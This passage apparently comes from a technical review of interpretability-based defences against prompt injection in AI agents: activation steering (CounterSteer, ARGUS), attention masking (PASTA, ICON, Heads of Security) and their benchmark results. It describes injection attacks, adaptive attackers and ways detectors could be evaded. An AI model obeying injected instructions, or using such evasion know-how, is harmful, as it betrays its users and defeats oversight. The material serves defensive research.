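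- $\sigma_\ell$ is a scale. Russinovich projects the activations from the fitting episodes onto $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_\ell$ and takes the standard deviation of the results.
- $\alpha_\ell$ is the steering strength, the number of these standard deviations to subtract.
- $\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$ is the original length of the activation. Dividing by the new length and multiplying by the old one means that the edit turns the vector without making it longer or shorter.

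In two dimensions, take the activation $\mathbf{h} = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, the direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}} = (1, 0)$ and a total shift $\alpha\sigma$ of 2. The calculation is:

1. Subtracting the shift gives $(3, 4) - 2\,(1, 0) = (1, 4)$.
2. The new length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.12$.
3. Multiplying by $5 / 4.12 \approx 1.21$ restores length 5 and gives about $(1.21, 4.85)$.

The component along the steering direction falls from 3 to 1.21. Rescaling raises the other component, which stands for everything else the activation encodes, from 4 to 4.85.

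The same shift applies to a harmless token with no component along the direction. An activation of $(0, 5)$ becomes $(-2, 5)$ and, after rescaling, about $(-1.86, 4.64)$, so ordinary text ends up on the negative side. Setting the component to zero would have left this token unchanged.

The same shift turns longer activations less. For $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, it gives about $(4.47, 8.94)$. The first component falls by a quarter, compared with 60% for $(3, 4)$, and the vector turns by about 10 degrees instead of 23. Injected text would weaken the defence if it made its activations longer, but Russinovich's attempts to write such text lengthened the instruction tokens' activations by less than 1%.

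The deployed shifts are large. Subtracting eight standard deviations moves an activation far outside the range seen in the fitting episodes, including those in which the model resisted the injection. Russinovich's overview diagram shows the injected tokens moving back among ordinary tool content, but he labels it a schematic, not a measurement.

Steering can make a model appear to overlook an injected instruction. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* examines responses to a related attack, delivered through an agent's tools, and finds that difference-in-means steering often worked by making the attack less salient rather than simply by producing more refusals. Russinovich saw something similar in a small test on gpt-oss-20b, where the model quoted the injected instruction in its reasoning in 7 of 24 undefended runs and in none of the 24 defended runs.

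### Why it edits all tool results, and only during prefill

Under Russinovich's threat model, the attacker can write only in tool results. Steering only tool results protects the user's request and the developer's instructions from side effects. If the input contains no tool result, the model's output is byte-for-byte identical to the undefended model's.

CounterSteer applies its vector to every email, without a gate to select which ones. A gate would leave harmless emails unsteered, but an attacker who evaded it would face no defence. The fixed strength still acts as a kind of threshold, and blandly worded injections that change a value in a legitimate call often get through. Russinovich attributes this to fitting the vector on wordings that claim authority.

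Editing during prefill is enough to change the cached keys and values that the reply draws on. Russinovich also tried steering every generated token, using a separate direction fitted for parameter manipulation, but found no detectable benefit at a strength the model could tolerate, so he left it out. CounterSteer therefore does not directly edit the tokens generated when the model copies an instruction from an email into its reasoning.

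### Layers and strengths in the five models

Russinovich chose the layers and strengths by search. A strength had to leave the model willing to act, and the planned searches also required it to keep at least 65 to 90% of the undefended model's benign utility. The deployed settings differ considerably:

| Model | Direction | Layers | Strength $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Difference in means blended 8:1 with a role axis | 12, 16, 20 | 8.06 |
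| Qwen3-30B | Difference in means | 8, 20, 32 | 12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Difference in means | 4, 28, 36 | 8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Difference in means | 20, 24, 28 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference in means | 12, 16, 20 | 5 |

The role axis comes from a probe that distinguishes user text from tool text, so the gpt-oss-20b vector is not purely a difference in means, although Russinovich generally prefers that method.

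The strengths cannot be compared across models. Raw activations differ greatly in size. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance of about 0.01 per dimension in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Multiplying by $\sigma$ corrects for the units, but $\sigma$ also depends on how varied the fitting episodes were, and the amount an activation turns depends on its length. For example, GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma-4-31B both have a strength of 8, but GLM-4.5-Air's uses a scale taken from a different fit. Measured in its own vector's standard deviations, GLM-4.5-Air's strength would be 17 or 18.

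### What it costs to fit and to run

The defence adds almost no time or memory to inference. On gpt-oss-20b, median prefill time was 0.181 seconds with steering and 0.182 without, while generation speed and peak memory were the same. The stored vectors take up about 15 kilobytes. Prefill times varied by about 35% between episodes, so these measurements rule out a large slowdown but not a small one.

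Running the model takes most of the compute needed for fitting, since calculating the direction needs only a CPU. Recording activations and fitting took about one hour for Gemma-4-31B and 2.3 hours for Llama-3.1-8B, although the Llama figure includes finding and fixing a bug. With the AgentDojo tests, the whole procedure for Llama-3.1-8B took about 8.6 hours. Larger models that write long reasoning take longer, and the AgentDojo tests alone took 12.2 hours on GLM-4.5-Air.

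The one-day figure comes from the last of the five models, after Russinovich had standardised the procedure. For gpt-oss-20b he had tried at least 16 directions, 16 strengths and 20 blends or other variants, and he has no separate record of how long that took. Someone fitting a new model would start from his released code, but the one-day figure assumes that the standard procedure works on that model.

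### Choices left to the researcher

Russinovich discloses three places where he relied on judgement beyond the planned tests and searches:

- He blended the role axis into the gpt-oss-20b vector.
- He centred some of the vectors on the requested action, which has since become the default.
- He accepted the GLM-4.5-Air direction although its agreement between separate portions of the data was only 0.31 to 0.33, well below the reference of 0.70. It went on to pass the causal test.

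The choice of samples also affects the steering direction. When Russinovich kept the same gpt-oss-20b samples and regenerated only the model's responses, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.974 to 0.977 with the deployed one. Adding 12 samples to the original 24 lowered the similarity to between 0.884 and 0.909. He did not test how well the vector from the larger set resists attacks.

A search this wide can also overfit the development data. On that data, one alternative configuration for gpt-oss-20b let through 6.3% of parameter manipulations hidden in web pages, compared with 12.6% for the deployed configuration. On the held-out test, the alternative let through 16.7% and the deployed configuration 4.2%. With only 24 test cases, those rates represent four successful attacks and one, but the alternative also did worse on both tests of tool hijacking. Russinovich rejected it under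 a selection rule he had set in advance.

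## How can steering act only when and as strongly as needed?

CounterSteer shifts every token of every tool result by the same rule, so it also alters emails that contain no injection. Lu and colleagues argue that most real inputs are harmless and that steering them would make the model's answers worse. Their defence, ARGUS, therefore uses a probe to decide whether an input contains an injection, and then sets the steering strength separately for almost every token. If the probe misses an injection, ARGUS provides no defence against it.

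### Injections in pictures, video and sound

Lu and colleagues presented ARGUS in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. It protects models that accept images, video or audio, where an injection can be a line of text in a picture or a spoken sentence in a recording. Existing datasets covered only images and narrow applications, so they built their own from three public collections of questions and answers:

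- **Images (VTQA 2023):** The injected instruction appears in black on a white strip joined to the edge of the picture.
- **Video (MSR-VTT):** The same kind of text fills a three-second clip at the start, middle or end.
- **Audio (Clotho-AQA):** A synthetic voice reads the instruction at the start, middle or end.

None of these injections covers up the original content, so a model that ignored the instruction could still answer the user's question.

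The training sets contain 10,312 image, 18,536 video and 8,107 audio samples, and each type of input has 1,000 validation and 1,000 test samples. The users' questions are similar across training, validation and test sets, but the attacks differ. The training attacks use 442 phrases to urge the model to perform a general-purpose task. The validation attacks use 100 other phrases and classification tasks. The test attacks all use a single phrase to tell the model to ignore all other instructions and print ten random characters. An attack succeeds if the output contains those characters, and the user's question counts as answered if the output contains the reference answer.

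### Which instruction is the model following?

To train their probes, Lu and colleagues took each attacked input and appended either the correct answer to the user's question or the correct answer to the injected instruction. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer and fitted a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. The probes were almost 100% accurate at most layers of both Qwen2-VL-7B, which they used for images and video, and Kimi-Audio-7B.

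Lu and colleagues conclude that the models know which instruction they are following, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The models did not choose these answers, so a probe could succeed by recognising the kind of text that came last. Length alone might have been enough, because the users' answers in the image set are mostly single words while the attackers' are often paragraphs. For the conference version, they had each model rewrite both kinds of answer in short, medium and long forms. This removes length as a clue, but the answers still differ in content.

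Steering is a better test of whether the direction matters to the model. The probe's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ points from following the user towards following the attacker. Lu and colleagues added or subtracted a multiple of it at each generated token:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} \pm \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

Subtracting the vector made the models answer more of the users' questions and follow fewer injected instructions. Adding it had the opposite effect. The effect was strongest between layers 8 and 18, and for each type of input, at least one steering strength stopped every attack on the validation set. Probe weights can therefore steer effectively here, although Russinovich avoided them for CounterSteer.

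### A defence direction with side effects

At the lowest strength that stopped every attack, the models still answered fewer questions than they did with no injection present. Excessive strength explains part of this, since accuracy fell once steering passed a certain strength, whether it pushed towards the user or the attacker. But at strength 30, Qwen2-VL-7B lost very different amounts of accuracy on images and video. Lu and colleagues infer that some defence directions are coupled with a direction that lowers the model's utility, so steering along one also moves the activation along the other.

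The opposite happened in some runs, where steering towards the attacker made the model better at the injected task than when it was given that task alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that the attack direction in these runs overlapped with one that improves performance generally. They did not isolate either utility direction, so their explanation rests on patterns in the accuracy figures.

Lu and colleagues trained a second probe with weights perpendicular to the first probe's, and a third perpendicular to both. For every type of input, at least two of the three exceeded 95% accuracy, so the difference between the two behaviours spans several dimensions. A defender can therefore search mixtures of these directions for one that does less damage, instead of accepting the side effects of a single direction. The search has to test mixtures on the model's answers, because high accuracy doesn't guarantee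 that each direction steers well by itself.

### How ARGUS processes an input

Before deployment, ARGUS mixes the unit vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ of the perpendicular probes at each steered layer:

$$\mathbf{V} = \sum_i \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Gradient descent adjusts only the coefficients $c_i$, not the model's weights. It seeks the mixture that maximises the probability of the correct answer to the user's question when the input contains an injection and steering is on. A mixture of perpendicular unit vectors is shorter than each of them (an equal mixture of two has length about 0.71), so in the preprint's formula the search can weaken the steering as well as change its direction.

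At inference time, ARGUS works in three stages:

1. **Detection:** A separate probe, trained on the same inputs with and without injections, reads layer 6 for images and video or layer 8 for audio while the model produces its first token. If it finds no injection, the other stages do not run.
2. **Steering:** ARGUS edits one middle layer for images, four for video and three for audio. The first generated token gets a fixed strength, 25 for images and 15 for video and audio, to turn the reply towards the user's question from the start. Every later token gets a strength computed from its own activation.
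3. **Final filter:** A probe for the two kinds of following reads a later layer at the last generated token. If it still classifies the activation as following the attacker, ARGUS replaces the whole reply with a refusal. The application therefore has to hold back the reply until it is complete.

For the later tokens, ARGUS retrains the steering probe with its weights parallel to the chosen mixture, which gives a boundary between the two behaviours along that line. In the conference version, the strength is

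$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{a} + b}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert} + \tau\right)$$

The fraction is the activation's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the attacker's side and negative on the user's. The margin $\tau$ is the average distance between the boundary and the training examples that follow the user. ARGUS subtracts $\alpha\mathbf{w}/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$ from the activation, which moves it to a point on the user's side at distance $\tau$ from the boundary.

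In two dimensions, let $\mathbf{w} = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, $b = -5$ and $\tau = 1$. Take a token with the activation $(4, 2)$:

1. The probe's raw score is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 2 - 5 = 15$.
2. Dividing by 5 gives a distance of 3 on the attacker's side.
3. Adding the margin gives a strength of 4.
4. The edit is $(4, 2) - 4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, -1.2)$, which lies at a distance of 1 on the user's side.

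A token at $(1, 0.25)$ is already 0.2 inside the user's side and gets a strength of only 0.8. One at $(-1, 0)$ is 1.6 inside, beyond the margin, so ARGUS does not steer it. The preprint has a slightly different formula that treats $\tau$ as a raw score instead of a distance. In the example, it would move the token only 0.2 past the boundary.

### Results for each type of input

The table gives the preprint's test results next to those for two of the defences that Lu and colleagues compared. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model to prefer the user's instruction. Removal uses a second model to edit the injected text out of the picture or video, but the researchers had no equivalent model for audio.

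| Input | Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility | Added time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | – |
| Images | Adversarial training | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 0 ms |
| Images | Removal | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 s |
| Images | ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |
| Video | None | 28.2% | 25.4% | 37.6% | – |
| Video | Adversarial training | 1.6% | 35.9% | 37.2% | 0 ms |
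| Video | Removal | 1.5% | 32.5% | 32.9% | 574 s |
| Video | ARGUS | 0.1% | 37.8% | 37.6% | 6 ms |
| Audio | None | 12.6% | 45.6% | 65.7% | – |
| Audio | Adversarial training | 1.4% | 55.8% | 60.9% | 0 ms |
| Audio | ARGUS | 0.0% | 58.0% | 65.7% | 4 ms |

ARGUS let through at most one attack in 1,000. It recovered about 82% of the accuracy lost to attacks on images, 62% on audio and all of it on video. Removal did slightly better on attacked images but took almost 13 seconds per image and nearly ten minutes per video. ARGUS is fast because all its stages happen during the model's ordinary run and add only probe readings and vector edits.

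Adding a warning to the prompt that told the model to ignore instructions in the file raised attack success from 25.1% to 31.5% on images and from 12.6% to 28.0% on audio. Lu and colleagues suspect that these warnings draw the model's attention to the injected text.

They also switched off parts of ARGUS one at a time. Each cell gives attack success followed by utility under attack:

| Version | Images | Video | Audio |
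|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.1% / 46.3% | 0.1% / 37.8% | 0.0% / 58.0% |
| Without the direction search | 0.1% / 44.5% | 0.1% / 36.4% | 0.0% / 54.4% |
| With fixed strength | 0.7% / 45.9% | 0.1% / 38.0% | 0.0% / 57.2% |
| Without the final filter | 4.3% / 46.4% | 0.8% / 38.5% | 1.0% / 58.2% |

The direction search adds 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points of utility, which fits the idea that the original direction had side effects. Computing the strength for each token helps less, adding 0.4 points on images and 0.8 on audio but losing 0.2 on video. The filter accounts for much of the near-perfect security on images, where steering alone lets through 43 attacks in 1,000. It also rejects a few correct answers, so Lu and colleagues suggest leaving it out where safety is less critical.

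Results were similar on three other models. On InternVL3.5-8B with images, attack success fell from 8.6% to zero and utility under attack rose from 53.1% to 59.7%. Protection was weakest on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with video, where 0.2% of attacks still succeeded.

The comparison doesn't include ARGUS without its detector, so it doesn't show how much accuracy ARGUS would lose by steering harmless inputs. Benign utility stayed the same because the detector classified every test sample correctly, but the test was fairly easy, since every attack used the same opening phrase and the same kind of task. Lu and colleagues also tested only one user instruction and one injected instruction at a time, and assumed the attacker had no access to the model's weights.

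### What a missed injection costs

In ARGUS the detector controls both the steering and the final filter, so an injection that gets past it faces neither. Let $d$ be the share of injections the detector catches, $s$ the attack success rate with the defence running and $u$ the rate without it. If the missed injections are as effective as the others, the overall rate is

$$d\,s + (1 - d)\,u$$

With the image figures, $s$ is 0.1% and $u$ is 25.1%. If the detector caught 90% of injections instead of all of them, the overall rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.6%. An attacker who could search for text that both escapes the detector and diverts the model would succeed more often, as the gradient search against BASIS showed.

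Russinovich leaves CounterSteer on all the time for this reason. He notes that the papers on ARGUS, AGRI and ICON, another defence gated by a probe, report no agent tests against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Their resistance to such an attacker is therefore unknown.

The drawback of the always-on design is that it also changes harmless text. On AgentDojo, CounterSteer kept 93 to 100% of the undefended model's benign utility, after an adjustment for differences in typography, but Russinovich reports larger losses on some tasks that require reasoning about the steered text. ARGUS showed no loss on harmless files, but its tests involved answering questions about a file without tools, so we can't tell from these results which design would reduce an agent's utility less. A gate makes more sense when most inputs are harmless and attackers are unlikely to study the detector, but if an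 attacker can try many messages and watch the results, that is a reason to keep the defence on.

### Deciding token by token

A gate can also work on single tokens. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, propose two methods that move a token only if it lies on the wrong side of a probe's boundary. Both start from the token's projection $\rho = \mathbf{h}^\top\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, its position along the steering direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. Higher values are better here, the reverse of ARGUS. If $\rho$ is below the boundary $m$, the new projection $\rho'$ is

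$$\rho' = \mu^+ + \alpha\,\sigma^+ \qquad \text{(Steer-to-Target-Projection)}$$

$$\rho' = \rho + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho) \qquad \text{(Steer-to-Mirror-Projection)}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections in examples of good behaviour. The target method sends every misplaced token to the same point. The mirror method moves a token further the worse its starting position, and at $\alpha = 1$ it reflects the token across the boundary. With a boundary at 2, a target of 6 and a mirror strength of 1, the methods compare with a fixed shift of 4 as follows:

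| Projection before | Fixed shift | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 5.8 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The token at 3 needs no correction, and only the fixed shift moves it. The token at 1.8 is barely on the wrong side, yet the target method moves it by 4.2, slightly further than the fixed shift does.

Herbster and colleagues chose much larger strengths than those in this example. For honesty, their target lies 36 standard deviations above the average of the honest examples, although those deviations were calculated from whole responses, which vary less than single tokens. Their mirror strength of 4 moves a token seven times as far above the boundary as it was below it.

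### Tests with malicious system prompts

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B with system prompts that told the models to behave badly. In the honesty test, the system prompt described a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect when the user asked about it. In the compassion test, the prompt told the model to be dismissive towards someone in distress. A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait being tested and, separately, for coherence (fluency, structure and grammar).

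These are the results on Llama-3.3-70B. They include accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether steering harms the model more broadly. The unsteered model scores 82.2%.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
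| Fixed shift | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

The methods' coherence scores are similar partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence under the good prompt. The methods differed more clearly in longer conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, coherence declined with the fixed shift but held up with the other two methods. Within single replies, the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed shift but stayed stable under the mirror method.

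The mirror method lowered MMLU scores the least but also restored the least honesty. The honesty gap was wider on Qwen3.6-27B, where the mirror method scored 54, compared with 80 for the fixed shift and 94 under the good prompt. On Llama, the target method lost many MMLU points because its per-token gate steered text that needed no correction. Ordinary text, such as exam questions, often fell below the honesty boundary, so the method pushed it to the distant target. The probe had learned that boundary from honest and dishonest replies, with no examples of neutral text. On Qwen, the target method lost at most about 0.6 MMLU points under honesty steering.

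Toxicity is a fairer test because Herbster and colleagues had not used it to develop the methods. With a prompt demanding insults, Llama scored 19.6 for non-toxicity. The fixed shift raised this to 85.0, the target method to 83.1 and the mirror method to 79.0. They then compared steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, steering three layers later than in the toxicity test. At the same strength, the fixed shift won only 6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The target method won 44 to 51% across its range of strengths, and the mirror method 49 to 53%.

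Where the methods act also matters. All the scores above come from steering both the prompt and the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only generated tokens on Llama, the honesty scores fell to between 38 and 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before generation starts. CounterSteer also makes its edits before generation, but ARGUS succeeds by editing during generation, so the best place to act may depend on the behaviour and the model.

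These experiments concern traits such as honesty rather than injected tasks, and an assistant can forward a security code to a stranger while remaining honest and polite. The malicious instruction is also in the system prompt, which the threat model for indirect prompt injection treats as trustworthy. To use either method against injections, a developer would have to fit a direction and a boundary to examples of injections that the model followed and resisted. The developer would also have to check where ordinary emails fall relative to that boundary, and whether an attacker can write instructions that stay on the safe side of it.

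## How does masking attention weaken an injected instruction?

Steering changes the vectors that later tokens attend to, while an attention mask leaves those vectors unchanged and changes how much weight each one gets. In the email example, the injected sentence keeps its keys and values, but the summary's tokens attend to it less.

### Lowering an attention weight

A head's attention weights $\alpha_t$ are proportional to $\exp(L_t)$, where $L_t = \mathbf{q}_T \cdot \mathbf{k}_t/\sqrt{d}$ is the score of token $t$. The step that turns scores into weights is called the softmax. A defender can edit the result by multiplying each weight by a factor $m_t$ and rescaling, so that the weights still sum to one:

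$$\tilde{\alpha}_t = \frac{m_t\,\alpha_t}{\sum_u m_u\,\alpha_u}$$

Tokens that need no change have $m_t = 1$. The defender can also edit the scores, by adding $\log m_t$ to each one before the softmax. Since $\exp(L_t + \log m_t) = m_t \exp(L_t)$, the new weights are

$$\frac{\exp(L_t + \log m_t)}{\sum_u \exp(L_u + \log m_u)} = \frac{m_t \exp(L_t)}{\sum_u m_u \exp(L_u)} = \frac{m_t\,\alpha_t}{\sum_u m_u\,\alpha_u}$$

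The last step divides the numerator and denominator by the original sum, $\sum_u \exp(L_u)$. The two edits are therefore equivalent, as Zeng and colleagues point out. A hard mask is the case $m_t = 0$, where the added term is $-\infty$ and the token's weight becomes zero. Language models already use such a mask to stop each token from attending to the tokens after it.

Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its weight on the user's request, 0.6 on the injected sentence and 0.2 on other text:

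| Step | User's request | Injected sentence | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Injection multiplied by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Rescaled (divided by 0.46) | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Hard mask, rescaled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A factor of 0.1 leaves the injection with 22% of its original weight, not 10%, because rescaling restores some of the weight. Rescaling also spreads the freed weight across all the remaining tokens in proportion to their existing weights, not just to the user's request. If the head had started with 0.05 on the request and 0.35 on other text, a hard mask would have raised those weights to 0.125 and 0.875. That other text could include a second injection that the defender missed.

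To favour the request, the defender has to boost it as well. In the table's example, doubling the request's weight and multiplying the injection's by 0.1 gives the request about 0.61 of the attention, the injection 0.09 and everything else 0.30.

### Boosting the user's instruction

Earlier work edited attention to make models follow instructions more closely, with no attacker involved. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark part of a prompt for emphasis. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01 and rescales. This has the same effect as multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 100 before rescaling.

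Zhang and colleagues selected the heads by editing one at a time on small training sets from several tasks and keeping those that ranked near the top on every task. PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's average score from 67.3% to 85.9% with heads chosen on other tasks. Editing every head made the model worse at a formatting task than it was without PASTA. They recommend editing 50 to 150 heads and warn against a factor of zero, which would stop those heads from attending to the rest of the prompt.

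Emphasising an instruction too strongly can make a model worse at using the content it needs to carry it out. In one test, GPT-J was given a biography and had to return the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. PASTA raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the correct occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. An email assistant could fail in the same way, since its instruction is short and everything it has to summarise is in the untrusted text.

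*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes instruction following as a competition between the instruction and rules the model picks up from the context, where attention influences which one the model follows. Its method, InstABoost, multiplies the attention on the instruction by a constant in every head. Across 15 tasks, it matched or outperformed other attention methods, several forms of activation steering and plain prompting, with less damage to fluency. PASTA and InstABoost both require the instruction's location, but neither involves detecting an attack.

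### How ICON detects an attack

*ICON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) edits attention only after detecting an injection. The paper argues that an agent doing its normal work draws on many parts of its context, whereas a successful injection concentrates attention on a few injected tokens, a pattern it calls over-focusing.

ICON measures it with entropy, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that generated token $i$ gives to input token $j$ in one head, $N$ the number of input tokens and $N_Y$ the number of generated tokens. The entropy for token $i$ and the head's Focus Intensity Score $S$ are

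$$E_i = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\log(a_{ij} + \epsilon), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{1}{N_Y}\sum_{i=1}^{N_Y} E_i$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined. With four input tokens, weights of 0.25 each give a score of 0. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of about 0.88.

The score does not depend on which token receives the attention, so a head focused on the user's request can score as high as one focused on an injection. ICON therefore uses a trained detector, the Latent Space Trace Prober, which looks at patterns across many heads:

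1. Wang and colleagues select a few layers according to their average Focus Intensity Scores.
2. For every head in those layers, ICON calculates the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the entropy over the generated tokens. Four layers with 32 heads each give 384 numbers.
3. A small neural network classifies these numbers as an attack or normal behaviour.

To keep the detector from relying on particular keywords, Wang and colleagues trained it on injections that a language model had repeatedly rewritten. The model chose malicious tool calls that suited the agent's current task and made the wording less conspicuous, as long as the agent still made the call.

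BASIS reads attention at the last input token, before the model replies. But ICON's detector needs generated tokens, so the agent would presumably have to regenerate a tool call to correct it.

### How ICON suppresses the injection

Once the detector finds an attack, a second component, the Mitigating Rectifier, edits the heads whose focus scores look abnormal. In each of these heads it selects the largest attention weights, up to a set share $\tau$ of the total number, and multiplies them by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

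$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,[1 + M_{ij}(\gamma - 1)]$$

$M_{ij}$ is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the others. In the example with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, selecting only the largest and using $\gamma = 0.1$ would give 0.43, 0.13 and 0.43, as before.

Wang and colleagues say ICON also amplifies content relevant to the task, but the formula has no term that does this. The user's request gains weight only through rescaling, which raises the weight of all unselected text. The rectifier also has no information about which tokens are untrusted. If an edited head puts its largest weights on the user's request, or on an email address the agent needs, the rectifier suppresses those instead.

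It is not entirely clear whether ICON multiplies attention weights or attention scores. Wang and colleagues call $A$ the attention weights, yet they place the multiplication before the softmax, where the head has only scores. Multiplying a score by $\gamma$ has a different effect from multiplying a weight. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a score of 4 falls to 2, which divides the token's weight before rescaling by about 7.4. A score of −2 rises to −1, which makes that weight about 2.7 times larger. If ICON does edit scores, it suppresses a selected token only when the score is positive.

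### ICON's results

Wang and colleagues tested ICON on three text models with three attacks: a plain command to ignore earlier instructions, a combination of several attack techniques, and TrojanTools, which adapts its injections to the agent's context. They compared it with four other defences: repeating the system instructions, putting delimiters around untrusted text, the tool filter MELON, and Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model that rejects suspicious inputs. The table lists attack success and then utility under attack, both averaged over the three attacks.

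| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% / 43.1% | 35.7% / 20.7% | 30.9% / 10.7% |
| Repeated instructions | 16.8% / 51.0% | 21.3% / 28.1% | 17.8% / 15.2% |
| Delimiters | 21.8% / 48.9% | 23.2% / 26.2% | 21.2% / 13.6% |
| MELON | 3.2% / 43.7% | 1.6% / 20.9% | 1.1% / 11.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.2% / 43.2% | 0.0% / 20.9% | 0.0% / 10.7% |
| ICON | 0.4% / 53.8% | 0.3% / 29.7% | 0.3% / 15.9% |

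ICON stops almost as many attacks as Qwen3Guard while letting the agent carry on with the user's task. Without attacks or a defence, the three models complete 69.8%, 34.5% and 20.1% of their tasks, so ICON recovers much of the loss but not all of it. Compared with repeating instructions, which needs no access to the model's internals, ICON mainly improves security; its task completion is only 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points higher.

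The abstract reports a utility gain of over 50%, but the averages for the three text models don't support that figure. Mean utility under attack is 33.1% with ICON and 24.9% with Qwen3Guard, a relative gain of about a third. The gain is larger on three models that accept images, where Wang and colleagues used Gemini as the detector for comparison. ICON averaged 47.2% utility under attack and Gemini averaged 28.8%, although ICON let through 2.9% of attacks and Gemini let through none.

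Wang and colleagues trained the detector on 255 TrojanTools examples in under two minutes. It has 31,553 parameters, compared with 8 billion for Qwen3Guard. The researchers compare training requirements in detail but don't report how much time ICON adds when the agent runs.

The detector transferred better to AgentDojo than to InjecAgent, another benchmark of injections in tool results. On AgentDojo it caught 98.0% of attacks with Qwen3-8B and 97.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. On InjecAgent it caught 80.1% with Qwen and 85.4% with Llama. The rectifier acts only after a detection, so it did not act on about 15% to 20% of the InjecAgent attacks.

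Wang and colleagues report no ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), so we can't tell whether choosing heads by their focus scores works better than editing all of them, or how much the results depend on $\tau$ and $\gamma$. They also don't report a false-alarm rate on harmless runs.

TrojanTools adapts to the agent's task and to failed attempts, but not to ICON's detector, even though Wang and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could try to spread an instruction over many tokens, so that no small group of them received most of the attention.

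### Learning a separate mask for each head

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a different way to choose what to suppress. Its defence, HoS, has no detector and is always on. The software running the agent labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. Trusted tokens include the system prompt, the user's request and the model's own output, while tool results are untrusted. Template tokens are the special markers around messages.

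Each head has a learned factor for every pair of labels, which plays the role of $m_t$ in the formulas above. For example, one factor controls how much trusted tokens attend to untrusted ones. HoS applies each factor by adding its logarithm to the attention score before the softmax. The factors lie strictly between 0 and 1, so HoS can reduce attention to untrusted text to nearly zero but never masks it completely.

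Shilov and colleagues trained the factors on pairs of responses to inputs whose data contained an injection. Training favoured the response that followed the user over the one that followed the injection, and left the model's own weights unchanged. For Llama-3.3-70B, they trained 46,080 factors, compared with 349 million parameters for SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model.

On AgentDojo, HoS reduced attack success on Llama-3.3-70B from 23.1% to 0.9% and raised utility under attack from 36.2% to 52.4%. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, it reduced attack success from 18.5% to 1.4%, but also reduced benign utility from 33.7% to 18.3%.

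Shilov and colleagues tested HoS against attackers optimised to defeat it, which has not been done for ICON. They used RL-Hammer, which trains a second language model by trial and error to write injections that work on a chosen target. The strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time against undefended gpt-oss-20b, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against HoS. That 10% came from an attacker trained on SecAlign, while the one trained on HoS reached 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. A better-trained attacker might therefore do more damage. Attackers with full access to the model could still break HoS, but they needed about three times as much computation to succeed on half the test cases.

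The learned factors also show why one setting for all heads would be a poor choice. Most heads in gpt-oss-20b learned to shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority learned to shift it towards that text. Shilov and colleagues tested the two groups separately on emails from LLMail-Inject, asking the model to summarise each email and flag any injected instruction:

| Factors switched on | Attacker's email sent | Injection flagged |
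|---|---|---|
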